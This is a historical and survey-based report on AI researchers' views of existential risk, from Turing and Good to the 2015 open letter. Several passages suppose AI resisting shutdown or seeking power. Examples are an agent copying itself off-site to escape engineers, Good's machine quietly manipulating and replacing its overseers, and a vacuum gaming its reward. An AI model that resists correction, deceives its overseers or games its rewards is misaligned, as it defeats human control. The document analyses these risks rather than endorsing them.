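# How mainstream AI researchers have regarded existential risk from advanced AI

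## What existential risk from AI means and how opinion on it is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or permanently and severely reduces humanity's power over its own future. AI researchers have argued about it since the 1950s and still disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Field cites both figures in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and ran a survey to find out why views differ so much. Much of the gap is disagreement about what machines will do, but people also use the same words to mean different things. Any summary of what researchers think also depends a good deal on which researchers are asked and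 how.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten humanity's entire future. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions the loss is permanent, because either nobody survives or the survivors can never recover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for disasters that reach roughly a tenth of the world's people but still leave room for recovery. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, fits this category.

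Existential risk from AI covers both extinction and disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer control what happens to them. Writers define disempowerment differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a milder state in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in private life. A researcher who includes that state could expect the same future as they do and still report a higher risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the main question on this point combined "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% to that question does not show how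 much of the 10% is the risk of extinction.

Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods or assume different conditions. Researchers often call their estimate a p(doom), for "probability of doom", and often give no deadline. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Some people also give an estimate that assumes a certain kind of machine exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Surveys tend to use a third term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who puts the risk at 20% if superintelligence arrives, and the chance of its arrival at 25%, puts the overall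 risk from it at 5%. A newspaper could report either the 20% or the 5% as that person's p(doom).

### Three routes

One risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might copy itself onto outside computers before its engineers can shut it down and continue gathering money and computing power from there.

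Misuse can occur even when an AI system does what its user wants. For example, a terrorist group might ask a system to help design a pathogen, and the system might comply. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one determined person do what used to take a team of experts.

The remaining route is error in systems that people depend on. Officers who have learned to trust an AI early-warning system might fire missiles in response to a false report of an attack. Some evidence for this kind of over-reliance comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though its task was very different from commanding missiles. The 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help, and they were less likely to fix the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes every other danger worse, not as a separate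 category.

Other writers classify the risks differently. Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, as summarized in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), covers misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural" harm, which arises between AI agents with no single system at fault. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans die, and classifies them by who, if anyone, meant to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) focuses more on speed, contrasting a sudden takeover with smaller damage to economies and political institutions that accumulates until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. A researcher can find the takeover absurd and the slow version plausible, but a single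 p(doom) estimate would not show this difference.

Loss of control can also happen gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether the systems undermined control or people passively gave it up. People might give it up because competitors do, or because the systems' decisions have come to seem better than their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, counting control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, so an AI that is merely erratic would qualify.

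### The basic argument for loss of control

Most of the dispute among researchers is about systems that actively escape control. Versions of the argument differ in detail, but the core has four steps:

1. People build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans of their own.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people want.
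3. Almost any goal gives such a system reasons to resist correction and to gather resources, so it does both.
4. The systems prevail, and people permanently lose their power or their lives.

Alignment aims to prevent step 2 by making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is difficult because a system can follow its instructions literally but defeat their purpose, or can learn a goal in training that nobody chose.

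Step 3 rests on a claim called instrumental convergence, which is that systems with very different goals can have reasons to seek the same things. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to maximise a company's profit will both fail if someone switches them off or rewrites their goals, and both will do better with more money and more computers. Steve Omohundro made this point in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", and Bostrom later named it. It requires no malice or fear of death. Carlsmith uses it to distinguish this danger from ordinary technological accidents. Fallout from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but a capable system that seeks power would also work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith hedges the claim, saying that the incentive exists by default for agents that plan in suitable ways and understand what power would do for them. The claim alone does not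 establish how strong the incentive would be in a real system, or whether training could outweigh it.

People use the same reasoning in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of inference. On the pessimistic side, 14 chains, from 12 speakers, end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity, often because it seeks to preserve itself and acquire resources. Another six chains, from four speakers, rely mainly on the claim that people cannot control something vastly more intelligent than they are, because it can predict and exploit them. The short version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* ends with AI systems directing the future in ways at odds with long-run human welfare, which does not require anyone to die.

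Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises, assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them to get roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 (in May 2022 Carlsmith raised this to more than 10%). Because the probabilities are multiplied, moderate differences at every step can put two people's estimates more than a factor of 200 apart. With the four steps above, someone who gives each step 80% ends up at 41%, someone who gives each 50% at about 6%, and someone who gives each 20% at below 0.2%.

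Doubters break the chain in different places. Cappelen and colleagues approach the matter from the other end and ask how humanity might survive, and their four "survival stories" line up fairly well with the steps:

| What the doubter expects | Step denied |
| --- | --- |
| The science proves too hard ("technical plateau") | 1, very capable systems |
| Humanity bans the research ("cultural plateau") | 1, very capable systems |
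| The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment") | 2, goals that differ from ours |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems ("oversight") | 4, the systems prevail |

Their list has no separate category for people who reject step 3 and think a machine will not resist shutdown unless someone builds it to. It also leaves out people who accept that all four steps could happen some day but deny that the day is close enough to worry about now. A sound objection to any one step is enough to defeat the argument. Cappelen and colleagues reply that ruling out any significant risk requires more confidence in these stories than they think anyone can reasonably have.

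### Who counts as a mainstream researcher

No register of mainstream AI researchers exists, so this report counts the following people, whatever their opinion about risk: people who have published papers at the main conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML; fellows of scholarly societies such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; writers of the standard textbooks; winners of major prizes such as the Turing Award; and senior staff at the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bostrom and Ord are excluded because they are philosophers. They shaped the argument, but their beliefs are not evidence of what AI researchers believe.

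These groups overlap, but there is reason to expect them to answer differently. The tens of thousands of conference authors qualify by publishing technical work, and many have never had reason to think hard about extinction. Field found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. Senior company staff see models before the public does, but they also chose to work at those companies, and many own shares. There are so few prize winners that two or three changing their minds would shift the balance of opinion among them.

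Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In one small example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the Grace question beforehand. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, whereas published researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Much of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend. That may not explain all of it, because the organisers had also added a qualifier to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

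Forecasters give lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Ord's figure for AI over the same period is about 10 percentage points. The Metaculus question does not cover disempowerment, so its result is not directly comparable with the researchers' 5%.

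### How to read opinion

Among the usual sources, only surveys produce numbers for a whole population, including people who would never write an essay or sign a letter about the subject. But surveys suffer from non-response bias if worried researchers are more or less likely to reply than uninterested ones. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague for this reason, and 15% of the researchers they contacted took part.

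The phrasing of a question can also change people's answers, and this framing effect can be huge for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. Researchers trained in statistics may be less affected by framing, but Grace and colleagues do not claim they are immune, and they add that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting.

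Signed statements identify the people who hold a view, whereas surveys report anonymous percentages. In May 2023 many of the field's leading figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Someone could accept that sentence whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and those who did not sign may have disagreed, been cautious or not seen the request.

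Textbooks give a steadier record of what a few respected authors think a student ought to know. Successive editions can show when opinion changed, but a new opinion may take years to reach print. Interviews are best for learning the reasons behind opinions. Vael Gates talked to around 100 AI experts and had them explain their views, which isn't possible with a multiple-choice form. But the sample is small, and the interviewer may steer the conversation.

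### Why the median and the mean differ

The 5% and the 16.2% from the 2023 survey describe the same answers to the same question, and people who quote only one of them can leave opposite impressions. Ten invented answers show how both can be right:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 80%

The median is the middle of the list. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, which is 160 divided by 10, or 16%. The three highest answers account for 130 of the 160 points. If the person at 80% came down to 30%, the mean would drop to 11% but the median would stay at 5%.

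"The typical researcher says 5%" is therefore a fair reading of the median, but "researchers say 16%" is a poor reading of the mean, since nobody on the list gave that answer and seven of the ten gave a lower one. The mean is the chance of catastrophe that someone would assign if they were about to pick one of these ten people at random and trust that person's judgement completely. Neither figure shows the spread of answers, which here runs from zero to 80%, with four of the ten at 15% or above.

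## What early AI researchers said about machines taking control, 1950–1999

The idea that machines might take control is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from the mid-1950s. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, discussed it on the radio in 1951. Over the next five decades, a handful of well-known researchers returned to it, including the statistician I. J. Good, who worked out much of the argument that people still use.

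### Turing and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said he thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another talk that year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered turning off the power "at strategic moments", but thought that even if this kept the machines subservient, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

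Turing did not think machines would take control soon. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and saying that if it came at all, it would come within the next thousand years. He expected people to lose control, which would now count as disempowerment, but he did not predict that they would die out.

Good, who had broken German codes with Turing in the Second World War, raised the possibility of extinction. In a 1959 paper, he expected a good enough machine to design a better one and so set off an "explosion" (quoted in lukeprog, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk). The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

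The best-known version of this argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

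Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition that the machine be docile. The condition is awkward because Good hoped to learn from the machine itself how to control it, which works only if the machine is already cooperative and honest.

The explosion also depends on how hard each improvement is, because progress could slow down if each step were much harder than the last. Good expected progress to speed up, based on guesses about cost. Good (1962) supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but that going from there to a baby Isaac Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could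 build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, doubling the budget would produce an ultraintelligent one.

Despite the danger, Good wanted the machine built soon. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it, which Barrat connects to the nuclear arms race and Good's wartime experience of computers that helped to defeat Germany. By 1970 Good was paying more attention to what could go wrong. Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and have them paid well. Later it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. The machine would not need to use force at the start, and each step might look like sensible advice at the time. Good concluded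 that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

Good later became much more pessimistic. In a short autobiography he wrote in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award, he said he now suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death.

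### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) warned about machines that carry out their instructions faster than people can notice that the instructions were wrong. His worry did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

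Wiener began by disputing the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. The program reviewed earlier games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as mobility and captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours, it could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer had completely effective control over them.

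Wiener's other examples are about badly chosen goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner realised that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive. With machines this fast, Wiener wrote, people need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

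Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an essay that Norbert Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which argued that machines do what people ask, not what they ought to have asked. The editor rejected two drafts, and Wiener dropped the piece.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any "intentions" a machine appears to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

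Samuel's reply answers the fear that a machine will develop a will of its own. A checkers program will not spontaneously decide to rule the world, and Samuel was right that people are responsible for what they build. But Wiener's examples do not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following the programmer's intention exactly as written. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions is even compatible with the later idea of instrumental convergence. A machine that can derive new aims from its original one could derive "keep running" and "get more materials" from "make bottles", although nobody programmed those aims.

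"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is also ambiguous. It is true in the sense that the program and its data determine what the machine does, but it would be reassuring only if it meant that the programmer knows what the machine will do, and that is false. Samuel could not predict his program's moves well enough to beat it. According to Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), he explained that the machine used no methods unknown to people and won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed. He may have been right, but this explanation concedes Wiener's point about speed.

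Samuel allowed one exception: a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its makers. He put the odds of anyone building one at about those of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He reasoned that nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to copy them, and that people's control over such a machine would grow with their understanding of it. Modern neural networks are far from copies of a brain, but they have weakened this argument because training sets their connections automatically, so engineers can build very capable systems without first understanding how they work inside. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, notes that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and doubts that researchers had clearly anticipated them.

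Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on Wiener's work that he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears "largely unjustified". He admitted that computers had become far more capable than Wiener had expected in the early 1950s, but thought this made no difference to the danger. His judgement was reasonable enough for the two decades since 1960, when no machine had come near to taking control of anything, but it could not settle what would happen with machines that did not exist yet. Researchers still use versions of Samuel's objection (see "Reasons researchers give for doubting the risk").

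### Michie's poll

Only one survey from these decades shows what less famous researchers thought. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published its results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, February 1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence responded. In one question, they could rate the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines as negligible, substantial or overwhelming.

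AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the respondents divided roughly equally between "negligible" and "substantial" risk, and far fewer chose "overwhelming". Around half of these specialists therefore saw more than a negligible risk, at a time when their technical papers hardly mentioned the subject.

Converting this into a percentage and comparing it with modern surveys would be a mistake. "Substantial" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, and the question had no deadline. The question also did not cover whether a takeover would be a catastrophe, and some respondents may not have thought so. Michie explained little about the method, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he had run the poll himself. There is no way to tell whether the 67 respondents were typical.

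The same people also forecast when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and their answers divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that these forecasts were not especially optimistic by the standards of early AI. More than four decades later, almost three quarters of them had not been proved wrong.

### Minsky, McCarthy, Moravec and Weizenbaum

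Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI as a field, expected rapid progress. Burck reports that in 1964 Minsky predicted computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and expected an era that intelligent machines would quite possibly dominate. Twenty years later, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, Minsky warned against giving powerful programs goals and letting them choose the methods, which is close to Wiener's point. He thought the worst danger would come from programs designed to increase their own power. Yet in a 1994 article in *Scientific American*, he asked whether robots would inherit the Earth and cheerfully answered yes, because they would be our children. Minsky seems to have held both views, and it is hard to say how much weight he gave to the warning.

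John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was as confident as Minsky about what machines could eventually do, but he refused to give dates because he thought progress depended on conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. His memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) says that machines will ultimately do any intellectual task that people can, faster and more reliably. He also doubted that people should give such a program a body and human-like goals. McCarthy thus treated a drive for power as something designers could choose to leave out. That might not be enough if instrumental convergence holds, because a machine could then seek power as a means to other goals.

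Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought intelligent machines were dangerous but wanted to build them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988), which lukeprog quotes, he wrote that such machines "threaten our existence", and that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he believed humanity had very little choice, because a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and a bigger and more capable culture would be more likely to survive it. This is a much weaker reason for hurrying than for building the machines eventually, since large asteroid impacts are very rare and a few decades of delay would add little to that risk. Moravec also regarded the machines as humanity's descendants and did not see their taking over as purely a loss, so researchers who agreed with his prediction could still disagree about whether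 the outcome would be a catastrophe.

Joseph Weizenbaum, also of MIT, worried instead about what people would entrust to computers. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should not give computers certain decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, even if computers could make them competently, because these decisions call for wisdom and compassion that come from living a human life. McCarthy reviewed the book with open hostility.

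Burck had already listed a similar fear in 1964, that the machine's neat answers would tempt people to give up moral and social decisions. Weizenbaum's argument is closer to the gradual loss of control in which people voluntarily hand over decisions, and it does not depend on superintelligence or on the machine resisting anyone. He objected to the handover itself, whether or not it ended in disaster, so counting him among the early believers in existential risk would misrepresent him.

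### Why the subject stayed marginal

By the mid-1990s the subject had moved only a little closer to the centre of the field. The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in 1995, touched on what would happen if AI succeeded, but there was no body of technical research on how to keep control of machines. The obvious explanation is that progress was slow. Researchers whose programs struggled to recognise everyday objects had little reason to plan for programs that could outwit governments. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1964 Burck found that he still stood by this. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

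There is good evidence that progress was slow, and Michie's poll shows that many researchers thought human-level machines were at least fifty years away. But more than a quarter of the respondents expected them by the early 1990s, within their own careers, so distance cannot fully explain why researchers gave the risk little attention. Good had also argued in 1970 that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too soon to consider them. He proposed an association to do this and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

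Concern about funding is another explanation. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s, after a critical report to the British government and cuts by the American military's research agency, and again in the late 1980s, when commercial systems disappointed their buyers. These periods became known as AI winters. The best evidence that money affected what researchers said about risk comes from a meeting shortly before the first winter. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men from AI research and related industries met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. They put off any action until the technology was more capable. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate was disingenuous, and that they were motivated partly by threats to their funding and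 partly by their own politically coloured expectations about the future. This is a historian's interpretation of ten people's motives, and it cannot show how the rest of the field felt.

The AI winters also came too late to have started the neglect, and could at most have prolonged it. Good had already remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, in a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

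The field's failed promises probably made grand predictions embarrassing, including warnings about takeover, which also assumed that very capable machines were coming. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* finds support for widespread over-optimism in some of the earliest published predictions, including Simon's claim in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create. Conitzer, an AI researcher, recalls that academics at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, were still averse to speculating about an intelligence explosion. He attributes this to the field's bad reputation for promising too much, which had taught researchers to prefer rigorous results to forecasts. His account is plausible, and Samuel's remark about paranoia shows how a respected researcher could talk about a colleague who gave such warnings. But one man's recollection and another's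 opinion don't show that anyone lost a job or a grant for raising the subject, and there is much less evidence of harm to careers than of slow progress.

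## From the first expert panel to the dispute over superintelligence, 2000–2017

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, set up a panel to consider the long-term future of AI. Its members met at Asilomar, California, and doubted that machines would escape human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later published a book that made existential risk from AI a famous subject, and researchers argued over two polls with seemingly opposite results. In 2017 AI researchers gathered at Asilomar and endorsed a principle about planning for existential risks.

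### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. Most were well-known AI researchers, among them Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who all took part in the later public argument.

Horvitz wanted AI scientists to examine the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to separate the myths from what could really happen. AAAI traced the fear to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's prediction of a "singularity", and to films about runaway robots. The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. They thought the two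 situations were different, however, because the biologists had suddenly gained the power to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The panel also wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do. Some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and for technical work on how likely one was and how it might turn out.

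These recommendations fit together awkwardly, because it is hard to assure people that an event is improbable while asking for research to define it. The interim report contains no vote and no probabilities, so "overall" could mean anything from near-unanimity to a sizeable dissenting minority. It also omits the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable. The closest it comes is the remark about slow progress.

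Many in the field expected slow progress. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) published the results of a vote at a 2006 conference that marked fifty years of AI research. The audience included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

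The panel was more willing to act on misuse. A second group of members imagined malicious software that would quietly learn about people over a long period and then carry out damaging attacks. They knew of no such software but thought it wise to work on defences before any appeared.

In a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had favoured careful study but had seen no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He thought the main cause was that machine perception had finally started to work.

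### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The panel gave the views of 25 people whom one society had picked. Vincent Müller, also a philosopher, and Bostrom tried to reach more people in 2012 and 2013. They sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised
- people who had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012, one on AGI and the other on its impacts and risks
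- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine

Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The rate varied from 65% for the AGI conferences to 10% for the Greek association. They think the rates differed partly because people at the conferences knew who was writing to them.

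For the question on long-run impact, respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. This was defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than in later surveys. Respondents then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows the average percentage each group gave to each outcome.

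| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

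On average, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 18%, but the most-cited researchers put it at 8%. The overall figure is high largely because of who replied. People from the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies and gave the highest average estimate, 24%. The 55 replies from the Greek association and the most-cited researchers averaged about 7%.

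People who attend AGI conferences are a poor sample of AI researchers because most of them already believe that machines with general intelligence are possible and worth building. They probably also expect the consequences to be large. The AGI group put a 52% probability on the two most extreme outcomes combined, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors, and also thought an "extremely good" outcome more likely. Many had probably heard the case for worrying about AGI, since the conference on risks was held alongside the main one. They could still be right, and they may have thought about the question for longer than anyone else in the poll.

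Müller and Bostrom describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also write that the vast majority of AGI attendees do technical work. A better distinction is that only two of the four groups consist of people who chose to attend a conference on the nature or future of AI.

The 8% is the more useful number for mainstream opinion, but it comes from 29 people. If one of them had moved from 0% to 100%, the average would have risen by more than three points. The other 71 did not answer. The invitation mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers", which may have put off researchers who thought the subject silly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom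 pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. On the whole, these three did not expect capable machines later than the others did, but three people are too few to show much, and the comparison covered only their predicted dates.

Müller and Bostrom thought their results were reason enough to study the danger. That conclusion would hold even if the figure were 8% instead of 18%. The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, addressed the sampling problem by polling researchers who had published at two major conferences (see "Surveys of published AI researchers since 2016").

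### *Superintelligence* and the open letter

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be disastrous if its goals were even slightly wrong, and that people would need to work out how to control it before they built it. He did not claim that such a machine was near, but in a line quoted by BioEdge, he likened people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed the book, and newspapers began to report on the risk of human extinction.

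Some leading researchers disliked the publicity. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, stressed how hard human-level AI would be to create. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said the worry in his field was "fear-mongering", which he thought could drive away students and investors and lead someone who believed the claims to attack researchers.

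Yet both men signed an open letter on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and published the letter soon afterwards. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Thousands more people signed later. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include LeCun, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Etzioni, Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Bostrom, Musk and Stephen Hawking.

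They could all sign because the letter was mild. Its signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It refers to "potential pitfalls" but never mentions extinction or superintelligence, so a researcher mainly concerned about self-driving cars could agree with every sentence. The signatures are therefore good evidence that prominent researchers wanted work on safety, but only weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe. The letter also had a practical effect. Four days after its release, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants along the lines it proposed, as Stop Killer Robots reported.

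The research agenda attached to the letter went further. Its authors were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook (see "How AI textbooks and university courses have treated the risk"), Daniel Dewey of Oxford and the physicist Max Tegmark. In the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided safety work into four problems:

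- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does not do something unwanted anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets credit for each bit of dirt it picks up could keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.
- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running. They put the question as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

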